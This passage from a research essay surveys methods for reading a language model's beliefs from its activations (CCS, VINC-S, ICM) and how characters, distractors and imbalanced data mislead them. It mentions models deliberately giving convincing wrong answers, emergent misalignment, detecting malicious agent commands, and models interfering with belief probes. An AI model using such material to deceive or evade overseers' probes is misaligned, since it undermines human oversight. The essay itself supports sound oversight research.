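In another experiment, Alice gives no opinion about the text in question, so the model has to work out what she would say. The task is to choose which of two topics a short text is about. Farquhar and colleagues began the prompt with three examples. In the ordinary version, Alice answers all three correctly. In the altered version, she correctly identifies a record as an album but says an audio company is an animal. The prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist and avoids saying "company". A new text follows, and the two halves of the contrast pair end with Alice choosing different topics.

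Half of the new texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which end of each probe meant "yes". Otherwise, they might have reversed a probe that was wrong about companies and counted it as right.

With the altered prompt, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. CCS still did well on the other topics, so these probes had not simply failed. They differed from the truthful probes only in their random starting point. Burns and colleagues would have kept the probe with the lowest loss, but a low loss is no reason to expect that probe to be truthful.

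PCA and k-means still mostly gave correct answers about companies, so CCS, the method with an explicit consistency condition, was misled most by Alice's opinions. However, this result comes from one model. In the original T5, CCS with either prompt had mostly learned to detect whether a text was about a company. In T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy remained high with both prompts, although Farquhar and colleagues did not try repeating Alice's views with that model.

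The wording of these prompts makes the results harder to interpret. In the company experiment, the text that the probe evaluates ends with a sentence such as 'Alice says "Choice 2"'. Given the prompt's description of Alice, this sentence is probably true when Choice 2 is the wrong topic for a company. A model that judged the sentence literally would therefore agree with the probes that Farquhar and colleagues count as misled. In the film experiment, the sentence is "I think it is positive", and the speaker apparently belongs to a group that always copies Alice.

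This is the circle of belief and meaning again, although Farquhar and colleagues don't make the comparison with Davidson. If a probe gives a high value to the sentence in which Alice calls a company an animal, the model might believe that the company is an animal, or it might interpret the sentence as being about Alice. Taking the meaning for granted is especially risky when the sentences report what somebody says or thinks. A researcher who wanted to know the topic would still get the wrong answer, but the fault might lie in her question.

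### How many points of view are there?

Burns expects few truth-like features, because a model would seldom benefit from working out what a particular person thinks. Huben, whose early critique found the main reported gain too small, thinks there could be hundreds. He points out that GPT models are very good at role-play, so they should capture much of the variety in human opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues also disagree with Burns. They argue that a model would predict internet text better if it represented the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and even different superstitions. They add that language models can represent enough features to include all of these.

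The two sides' numbers are fairly close. Choosing among 500 candidates takes about nine bits, and Burns was prepared to accept ten. It is less clear where a researcher would get those nine bits. Burns's test for excluding the human view relies on people having no opinion about questions that only the model can answer. But Huben imagines characters who share the model's superhuman knowledge and differ in their politics, such as an anarchist and a liberal. Both might answer the hard questions confidently.

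Huben expects such views to disagree in complicated, overlapping ways, and the majority may be wrong. CCS was wrong about 29 percent of the time on average, so a researcher would struggle to tell whether two similar results reflect different views or noisy readings of the same view. Huben accepts that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the other views, but he wants experiments to confirm this.

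Burns and his critics disagree partly because they count different things. Burns counts features that a model represents consistently, whatever the text is about, while his critics mostly count views that a model can represent when they are useful. A model could have thousands of views available but only two or three active while it processes a text about cats. Burns's list would then be short for any one question. But a prompt that mentions Alice adds her view to the list, and one competing view was enough to mislead the probes.

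In a 2024 talk about his work with Farquhar and colleagues, Vikrant Varma suggested that researchers go beyond consistency by studying the inner structure of networks, in case the networks represent truth differently from other features that satisfy the same conditions.

### Models trained to make Bob's mistakes

A model might keep track of the truth while stating a character's false beliefs. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob".

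Bob's mistakes follow rules. When checking sums, he accepts an answer if its first digit is one too high, so he would say that 22 + 59 = 91. He thinks a city is the capital of its region if it is the largest city there. He judges a review to be positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. Mallen and colleagues made 12 sets of questions like these and trained eight language models on each set separately, producing 96 "quirky" models.

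They considered three hypotheses about how such models represent what Alice and Bob think:

- A model represents only the opinion of the person in the prompt. Nobody could then read the truth from its activations while it was answering as Bob.
- It represents both opinions all the time, whoever is in the prompt.
- It always represents the truth, or the opinion of some typical person, and modifies this to suit the speaker. They called this the "Chameleon" hypothesis.

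For the test, they trained probes on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's answer were the same, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. They then applied the probes to prompts with Bob, where the two answers often differed. In the hardest version of the test, they trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

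They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing. On the hard questions, a probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. They then calculated how much of the gap between these scores each method recovered:

share recovered = (probe's score − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

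The best method scored 0.79 and recovered about three quarters of the gap. The table gives the percentage recovered. All four methods use contrast pairs.

| Method | Trained on Alice, tested on Bob | Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones | Trained on all questions, tested on Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | 89 | 75 | – |
| Difference of means, with labels | 85 | 72 | – |
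| CCS | 66 | 54 | 15 |
| PCA | 66 | 54 | 36 |

The first two columns suggest that probes can pick up a model's own view. Even probes trained without labels recovered more than half of the gap while the model was giving Bob's answers. But to get those results, Mallen and colleagues had to choose prompts in which they already knew that the model was answering truthfully. The last column shows that the unsupervised probes did much worse when trained on all the prompts, which is how such methods are meant to work. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA do not benefit directly from being unsupervised.

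The results also depended on the layer. In the middle layers, probes trained on prompts with Alice usually still tracked the truth on prompts with Bob. In later layers, they sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did almost as well as at its best layer on the kind of prompt it was trained on, which required no knowledge of Bob. CCS and PCA probes rarely tracked the model's output instead of the truth, and those that did well on Alice's easy questions usually did well on Bob's hard ones too. Probes trained with labels were more accurate, but their performance on Alice's easy questions was a less reliable guide to their performance on Bob's hard ones.

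Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers and tested them on prompts with Alice. These probes tended to keep giving Bob's answers, although the model was now giving the correct ones. This supports the hypothesis that both opinions are always present. It also means that Bob's opinion could be mistaken for the truth even when the prompt doesn't mention him.

Clearer questions helped the unsupervised methods. When Mallen and colleagues varied the prompt style for Mistral 7B, the share of the gap that CCS recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 67 percent to roughly zero. It rose to 52 percent when they ended every prompt by asking whether the statement was factually correct. But ambiguous questions can't be the whole problem. One task asked whether Bob thinks a given city is in the Northern hemisphere. Although this is literally a question about Bob, the best probe still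 recovered 92 percent of the gap between his errors and the facts.

### Why Bob may be a special case

Mistakes that researchers train into a model may be easier to separate from the truth than beliefs the model simulates. Mallen and colleagues changed the models as little as they could, but they think the training probably overwrote some existing circuitry. Bob's opinions also didn't have to share space with large amounts of other knowledge. They find it implausible that an ordinary language model represents Jennifer Aniston's opinions in most contexts, because its activations don't have room for everyone's.

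Bob is also a very simple character. Each model learned one of his rules, for one kind of question, from thousands of examples that differed from Alice's mainly in the name. An anti-capitalist in a novel, by contrast, has opinions about wages, property and her neighbours, and a model has to work them out from its training text. The clean separation between Alice and Bob may therefore depend heavily on how the researchers trained the models.

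Mallen and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that a model might use a single process for every answer, one that departs from the truth only on questions people can't check. There would then be no contexts with a trustworthy character like Alice in which to train a probe.

### Does a model that plays Darwin believe in the aether?

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests characters that models have already learned about from their training data: ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of various periods. It matches false statements that each person would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so their truth cannot explain any difference in how the model treats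 them.

They read the model's view with a probe trained on ordinary statements labeled true or false. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also challenged the model after it made a false claim, to see whether it would stand by the claim, and asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

A prompt describing the character made the model say it was that person every time, but hardly changed its representation of truth. Training it on 300 answers in the character's voice also made little difference. Two other kinds of training had larger effects. In Open Character Training, researchers describe a character's outlook, train the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then train it on the character's reflections about itself. Emergent misalignment happens when training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes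 a model behave badly on many other subjects. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stands by the false claim (%) | Reasons from it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the character's voice | 0.05 | 14 | 34.5 |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62 | 70 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because it covers different falsehoods, and the shift of 0.28 is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities. But the differences are large enough to suggest that opinions a model at first only acts out as a character can become part of how it represents the world. After light training, the model often withdrew a false claim when challenged, though it kept speaking as the character, whereas after deeper training it usually defended the claim. If enough training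 can turn a character's view into the model's own, the difference between the two is a matter of degree.

When a model adopts a character through a prompt, the results suggest that a probe can distinguish the model's view from the character's. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate falsehoods the character would accept from those it would reject. This probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the direction for truth (cosine similarity −0.003).

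Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probes might track how likely or coherent a statement is. A statement's score did predict whether the model would defend it, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.21. They also used labels to find the direction for truth, so their success doesn't show that the direction could be found from coherence. And since the labels reflect what educated people now accept, the experiment separates Darwin's opinions from modern opinion but doesn't separate modern opinion from the model's own view, the distinction that worried Burns.

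Researchers can study a model's beliefs by changing its context, but the results are hard to interpret. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), this is because models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals do, and because models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. Suppose a researcher tells a model that the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome last week, and it then gives directions to the tower in Rome. The model may have changed its belief, or it may be role-playing. If she is studying deception, she also has to consider that it may be misleading her on purpose.

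### Is there a believer behind the characters?

A sceptic can object that the model has no beliefs of its own for any of these experiments to find. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) recommends describing chatbots as playing roles, which lets us talk about what a character believes without implying that the model believes anything.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has learned a part. They add that the model does not settle into a single character. At each point it maintains a distribution over all the characters that would fit the conversation so far, and it refines this distribution as the conversation goes on. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) treats the helpful assistant as one more character, the one a model plays by default. It also points out that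 a user can rewind a conversation and run it again differently. If a model only plays roles, it has no beliefs of its own for CCS to find.

Coherence would not reveal that the believer was missing. Suppose the conversation so far leaves two possible speakers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The first gives "The earth is flat" a probability of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.2. The average probabilities for the sentence and its negation are:

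"The earth is flat": 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

"The earth is not flat": 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38

Suppose a text could come from either of two speakers, each with coherent probabilities, and a probe finds an average of the two. If the average is weighted the same way for every sentence, it also obeys the laws of probability, so its values for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The probe could therefore find a coherent opinion that neither speaker holds. The confidence term in CCS would penalise an average near 0.5, but it would not penalise the average where both speakers confidently agree.

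Davidson's interpreter doesn't face this problem, since she starts with a speaker who holds sentences true. Interpreting a model is more like reading a novel, where the characters have opinions but it would be odd to ask which of them the novel shares. But a novelist has to know where Paris is to make a character wrong about it deliberately, and this suggests a reply to the sceptic. Alice gives wrong answers only about companies, so a model that predicts her answers has to detect whether a text is about a company. It would need the same information to play someone who answers honestly. Some of a model's internal states should therefore guide what it says in many different roles, and these states could count as attitudes in Chalmers's weaker sense, which doesn't require a mind.

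The experiments with Bob and Darwin support this reply, because in both cases the truth remained readable while the model was saying something else. *ANIMASK* (2026) adds some behavioural evidence. Six models played characters from 40 stories, and the researchers compared each character's action at 3,846 decision points with the model's choice when the persona was removed. In three cases out of four, the model's default choice was one that the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious. This shows that a cautious temperament persists from one role to the next, but not that opinions about the world do.

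In *Large Language Models*, a summary of his views, Shanahan says that current limitations could be overcome in ways that would gradually make more literal talk of belief legitimate, though he advises caution in the meantime.

Someone who wants to know whether a program is secure needs the information that the model uses regardless of which character is speaking, and she can look for it without settling whether the model has beliefs. She could change the character and see which candidate feature still gives the same answers. A feature that encodes Alice's opinion should change its answers about companies when a different character is speaking, while a feature that encodes the topic should not.

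However, some representations other than the model's own beliefs would also pass this test. Mallen and colleagues could still read Bob's opinions from the model's activations when the prompt named only Alice. The model's estimate of what most people think could also stay the same when the speaker changes, even on questions where most people are wrong.

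## Do stronger coherence conditions or a few labels repair the method?

The CCS loss requires very little coherence because it only compares a statement with its own negation. An obvious repair is to require more. Researchers have looked for features that give the same answer however a question is worded, and for sets of answers that fit together. They have also tried adding labels from questions that people can easily answer.

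### The same statement in different words

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, began work on VINC-S, a successor to CCS. Its main new condition was paraphrase invariance. Someone who believes that cats are mammals also believes that every cat is a mammal, so a probe for beliefs should give the two sentences nearly the same score.

The researcher writes each statement and its negation in several wordings. For a direction *w* of length 1, let *x* be a statement's average score across its wordings and *y* the average score of its negation. VINC-S looks for the direction that maximises

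α [Var(x) + Var(y)] − βV − 2γ Cov(x, y) + σS

The first term favours directions along which scores vary a lot between statements. V is the variance between wordings of the same text. Cov(x, y) is negative when statements with high scores have negations with low scores, so subtracting it rewards consistency. S grows with the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, and calculating it requires some labels. The researcher chooses the weights α, β, γ and σ. If α and γ are equal and the others are zero, VINC-S reduces to PCA on the contrast pairs. If only σ is above zero, it reduces to the difference of means.

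Suppose three wordings of "Cats are mammals" score 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 along one direction, and 3, 0 and −3 along another. The variance between wordings is less than 0.01 along the first direction and 6 along the second. The second direction probably measures style, and V penalizes it heavily.

VINC-S finds the best direction exactly, so it doesn't depend on a random starting point as CCS does. But EleutherAI still needed labels to decide which end of that direction meant "true".

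EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the models that Mallen and colleagues had trained to answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. EleutherAI trained each probe on Alice's easy questions and measured how often it ranked a true statement above a false one on Bob's hard questions. Averaged over all layers, VINC-S scored 0.648 with its best settings, compared with 0.63 for the difference of means and 0.611 for PCA. EleutherAI describes the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful".

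Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. The variance term helped more, although the team had suspected it would be useless because it had no principled justification. The consistency term, which does have one, made the results worse when they averaged over all layers. Schouten and Bloem found something similar in Llama-2, where the confidence term accounted for most of CCS's performance.

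The test may have been unfair to VINC-S, because EleutherAI read the activations at the answer, a position the models' special training had not covered. A later study of how weak supervisors can train strong models also found paraphrase invariance unhelpful, though EleutherAI thinks it could become more useful as models improve.

We also have reason to expect little from paraphrase invariance on these questions. It can exclude a feature that depends on wording, but a character's opinions are about the same things as the model's own and are just as stable under rephrasing. Bob, for example, would think that the largest city in a region is its capital however we phrased the question.

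### Labels that predict one another

In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Collin Burns, extend coherence to a whole set of answers. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another, without using the model's activations. They then use those labels to prompt or train the model.

The full paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gives each set of labels a score with two parts. One is mutual predictability:

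mutual predictability = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label, "True" or "False". To find each probability, the researchers put all the other labelled claims into the prompt, add xᵢ at the end, and record the probability the model gives to yᵢ. The total is 0 if the model is certain of every label and negative otherwise.

The other part counts contradictions. For example, two different answers to a sum cannot both be true, and two replies to a user cannot each be better than the other. The full score is

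score = α × mutual predictability − contradictions

where α is usually between 20 and 50.

The paper illustrates this with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. The table uses invented probabilities and α = 50 to show how the score might work. For simplicity, the four labels in each row have the same probability. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

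| Claims labelled "True" | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183.3 |
| All four | 0.98 | −0.08 | 4 | −8.0 |

The labels in the third row contain no contradictions, but they fit no single idea of harmlessness, so the model has trouble predicting one from another. The second row reverses every label in the first, and CCS could not tell the two rows apart. ICM can, because the model has already learned something about what "harmless" and "True" mean. ICM therefore needs no labels to decide which end means "yes".

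The last row shows a weakness in the score. Given three claims labelled "True", a model will readily predict the same label for a fourth, and with α at 50 the penalty for contradictions is too small to outweigh this. In experiments, maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so the search also removes them directly.

The search begins with about eight claims and gives them random labels. At each step it does the following:

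1. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
2. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
3. Keep the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount *d*, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T).

T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 percent chance of being accepted at the first step, but only about 2 percent at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. In a test on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

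### Closer to Davidson, with one difference

Davidson's interpreter tests a whole set of meanings together, and ICM treats labels similarly. The right label for one claim depends on the labels of all the others, and the search can revise an early label when later ones make it look wrong. A CCS probe can give contradictory answers to different questions without increasing its loss, whereas in ICM the model would probably assign a low probability to a label that clashed with the others. Wen and colleagues do not mention Davidson, but they suspect that mutual predictability enforces many probabilistic connections that simple logical checks would miss.

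Davidson's interpreter uses her own standards of rationality to judge whether a speaker's beliefs fit together, whereas ICM relies on the model's predictions about which labels go together.

The paper presents mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many prominent features satisfy the logic of negation. It answers their first theorem, because a labelling chosen by coin tosses has a perfect CCS probe, but no model could predict its labels from one another. However, a model could very easily predict the labelling "yes whenever the question ends in Banana" from a few examples. A character's consistent opinions should be predictable too, once the model has recognised the character.

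*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* connects ICM with an older philosophical debate about "reflective equilibrium", John Rawls's term for the state people reach when they have revised their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. Some philosophers worry that the reasoning is circular if every belief can support every other. ICM allows such mutual support, since it conditions each label on all the others. The paper's coherence measure instead takes the labels in order and conditions each one only on those before it.

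The choice can matter. Suppose a model is certain that two claims have the same truth value, and gives a probability of 0.9 that both are true and 0.1 that both are false.

| Labels | Each label given the other (ICM) | Labels taken in order |
|---|---|---|
| Both "True" | log 1 + log 1 = 0 | log 0.9 + log 1 = −0.11 |
| Both "False" | log 1 + log 1 = 0 | log 0.1 + log 1 = −2.30 |

ICM gives both sets of labels a perfect score, because each label fully supports the other. This is a small version of Russell's example of a novelist whose invented past is perfectly coherent. Scoring the labels in order removes the second label's support for the first, so the unlikely pair scores worse. But it is then the model's initial opinion about the claims that decides between the two sets, so coherence alone still isn't enough.

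Coherence between answers may also expose deception. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* reports a preliminary experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5 answered small groups of related maths problems, either honestly or with instructions to be wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it was shown each solution separately. But the honest solutions raised one another's probabilities more than the deceptive ones did.

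### How well does ICM work?

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* compares training on ICM's labels with training on other labels. The tasks were to judge solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), to judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and to guess which of two blog posts a man wrote.

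| Task | Benchmark or human labels (%) | GPT-4o's labels (%) | ICM's labels (%) | CCS probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

For Alpaca, each human label came from one person, while the test answers came from a majority of four people, which helps explain how ICM could do better than the human labels. The comparison with CCS isn't equal, since ICM retrains the model and CCS only trains a probe. CCS still scored 10 to 28 points below ICM, even with its best layer and the better choice of which end of the probe counts as "true".

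The blog posts come closest to testing the method beyond human ability. Five annotators were right about 60 percent of the time on the test examples, so a method that had found "what a human would say" should have scored about the same. ICM scored almost 80 percent. So here the labels followed what the model could detect rather than what people would guess. But people's guesses about who wrote a blog post, unlike widespread misconceptions, are unlikely to be a prominent feature of the model.

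Another experiment suggests that ICM's labels reflect the model's view. The researchers took correct labels and changed some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better than models prompted with the altered ones. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's mistakes are consistent with the model's understanding of the task. We should expect such mistakes if the method is recovering beliefs, some of which are false.

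Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun. They conclude that the method can't elicit a concept unless it is already prominent in the model. This result is only weak evidence against using ICM to find out what a model believes, because the researchers invented the preference, and a method that reported it as the model's opinion would have been wrong.

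The basic version of ICM can't handle long texts, because all the labelled examples have to fit into one prompt. A later version gets round this by training models on most of the labels and having them predict the rest. The researchers used it to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which on average matched one trained on high-quality human labels. The ICM assistant was better at chat and safety but worse at maths and code, perhaps because the human labels for maths and code were especially good.

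### Which part of ICM matters?

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later tried to explain these results in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They removed ICM's search for mutually predictable labels, tested its other parts separately, and found that much simpler methods do nearly as well.

The first test used prompts containing a few examples with random labels. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, this closed 53 to 93 percent of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labeled examples. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the gain must come from showing the model the task's format and subject. On the blog posts, however, a prompt with random labels did clearly worse than one with no examples.

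Their next method, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, uses the model's own answers as examples:

1. Ask the model to label some claims without any examples.
2. Put eight of those claims and labels into a prompt, half "True" and half "False", and ask the model to label new claims.
3. Repeat with more examples, taken from the latest answers.

With contradictions also removed after each round, the method closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap on the first three tasks and did about as well as correct examples on the blog posts. The method never calculates mutual predictability but probably increases it, because the model takes earlier labels into account when choosing each new one.

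Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the contradiction check ICM used on TruthfulQA grouped answers by their correct labels. For example, "London", "Rome" and "Moscow" are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. The check required them to be all true or all false, and they can't all be true because only one city can be the biggest. ICM was supposed to use no labels, but the check gave it some information from them. Removing the check lowered ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, so the leak doesn't explain the whole result.

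They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65 percent and fell to 60. A researcher would need labels to find the peak and stop the search there.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* reports a milder version of this problem with its own search. Over 40 rounds of labelling maths problems, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 25 percent to an average peak of 46 percent, then fell to 36 percent. The peak came after about 20 rounds on average, but the timing varied between runs. The paper suggests that the search can settle on answers that are highly coherent but less accurate, and recommends stopping early.

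More data did not close the remaining gap. Increasing the training set from 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy by about 10 points with correct labels, while the accuracy of Shrivastava and colleagues' unsupervised methods mostly stayed the same or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size. A large set of correct labels can teach a model something new, which no method for eliciting existing beliefs can do.

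All these tasks were also favourable, because the training sets were roughly balanced, every claim had a right answer, and no other feature was more prominent than truth.

### Tests with a more prominent rival

Canavan and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They substituted bootstrapped few-shot prompting for ICM because ICM takes a lot of compute, so their results are only indirect evidence against ICM.

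*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* first adds distractions to pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. In one version, the prompt says that a professor gave a certain answer, which matches one of the two solutions at random. In another, one solution has extra exclamation marks and question marks, and in a third, one solution is rewritten in the past or future tense. In its tests, the professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Most stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy with the altered punctuation, and within 2 points with the altered tense.

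This order fits the view that prominence determines what a method finds, since an expert's opinion should matter more to a language model's predictions than a change of tense. The most harmful distraction, the professor's opinion, resembled a belief. Cluster normalisation, which had greatly reduced the effect of random words in film reviews, did not noticeably help CCS or PCA with this distraction.

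Two other datasets needed no added distraction. One of them, LIAR, contains statements by politicians and other public figures, with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. When they asked whether it was factually correct, all the methods except combinations of many PCA directions still matched the political labels better.

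The other dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting predicted whether it was toxic about as well as whether it was explicit, or better.

These failures seem more serious than the one with "Banana" and "Shed", because the rival feature was a normal part of the text and the prompt made clear what the researcher wanted to know. They are also harder to correct than the mistakes an interpreter of people would usually make. If a man answers a factual question as though it were about politics, the interpreter can ask him again in other words. A researcher using an unsupervised probe can't correct the mistake this way unless she already suspects that something is wrong.

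### Mostly true or mostly false

CCS needs right and wrong answers to be roughly balanced, but in many important uses they won't be. A researcher looking for malicious code, for example, will mostly have harmless code to train on.

CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct maths solutions than when trained on balanced sets, as expected. But when trained only on incorrect solutions, they did as well as with balanced sets or better. This is puzzling, because subtracting the means should remove truth equally in both cases. Canavan and colleagues don't explain the result. Perhaps some errors are much easier for the model to detect than others, which would leave some variation along the truth direction even after the subtraction.

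Another test used sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent. Some were harmless, and others ended by running dummy malware. When at least 99 percent of the training sequences were harmless, no method that relied on this training data ranked harmless sequences above malicious ones more than 75 percent of the time. A probe trained only on simple labelled comparisons of numbers was not affected by the proportion of harmless sequences. It scored 87 percent with the larger model but only 67 percent with the smaller one. Labels from an easy task can therefore help a lot, though apparently not with every model.

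### Beliefs where there may be none

The last test mixed maths solutions with political claims, such as the claim that the law should recognise the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. Canavan and colleagues wanted a method to give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in between to the political claims, which have no objectively correct answer. They measured this with

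relative confidence = ½ Var(M) ÷ [½ Var(M) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (m − p)²]

where M and P are the scores for maths and politics, and *m* and *p* are their averages. Invented scores show how it behaves.

| What the method does | Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is confident only about maths | 4 and −4 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Is equally confident about both | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 | 0.5 |
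| Sorts claims by subject | 4 and 2 | −2 and −4 | 0.05 |

Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, including some that ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones more than 80 percent of the time. CCS failed because it separated maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting was good at maths but treated political claims as equally factual, and classified all the liberal answers as correct.

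None of these researchers discusses charity, but we can see the result as charity misapplied. The confidence term in CCS requires a definite belief about every sentence, even one about the number of stars in the Milky Way, and the principle of charity doesn't. The mistake is worse with political claims, because a response to them may not be a belief about a fact at all. Lewis's interpreter attributes desires to Karl as well as beliefs, so she could decide that he wants a certain law and leave open whether he thinks anything objective makes it right. CCS can't represent such a preference, because it only sorts sentences into "true" and "false".

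The test can't rule out that the model does hold the liberal claims true, because Canavan and colleagues chose the desired scores from the nature of the claims, not from evidence about the model. But the method can't show whether the model holds them true either, because it gives the same kind of confident answer to a sum and a political slogan.

Another weakness of the test is that it mixed maths solutions with political claims, which look so different that sorting them by subject was unusually easy. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture was unrealistic.

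### A little correspondence

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was to train a single probe on two losses at once, the CCS loss on the hard task and an ordinary labelled loss on an easy one:

total loss = CCS loss on hard questions + λ × labelled loss on easy questions

The easy task was to judge which of two numbers is larger. In terms of the principle of charity, labels from this task add a little correspondence to coherence. The probe has to be right about some simple, easily checked facts and consistent about everything else. The labels also determine which end of the probe means "true".

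Easy labels can exclude a rival direction only if it gives wrong answers on the easy questions. Suppose that, along some direction, a text scores 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, with 3 added if a professor agrees with it and 3 subtracted if he disagrees. The easy comparisons mention no professor, so the direction classifies all of them correctly. On the maths problems, a true text that the professor rejects scores 1 − 3 = −2, and its false opposite scores 2. The two scores are consistent and fairly confident, so both losses are low, but the probe's answer matches the professor's every time.

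The other remedy was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least one had found truth. Canavan and colleagues used 128 or 256 random directions, or the same number of PCA directions, and set their weights in two ways:

- By consensus: add the probes one at a time, and reverse any that disagrees with the current combination on most questions.
- By easy labels: give more weight to probes that do well on the number comparisons. A probe that ranks 90 percent of those pairs correctly gets about 55 times the weight of one that guesses.

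Consensus has an obvious weakness. If most of the probes respond to political leaning, reversing the ones that disagree only strengthens the mistake.

Both remedies sometimes helped. On LIAR, only combinations of PCA directions matched factual accuracy better than they matched politics, but they didn't repeat this success on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, the PCA combination weighted by easy labels ranked the maths solutions relatively poorly. No method did reliably well on all three challenges, with or without the remedies.

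This doesn't rule out every combination of coherence and labels. The labels came from one very simple task, and adding a few similar tasks made little difference in early trials. Labels from cases where a professor is wrong would exclude the direction in the example above, but the researcher has to think of each rival direction in advance. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods with richer logical conditions than those of CCS and bootstrapping, or a model that deliberately interferes with attempts to read its beliefs.

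### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues could identify all these failures because they had the correct answers. Someone who needs an unsupervised method does not have those answers, and everything else she could check might look reassuring.

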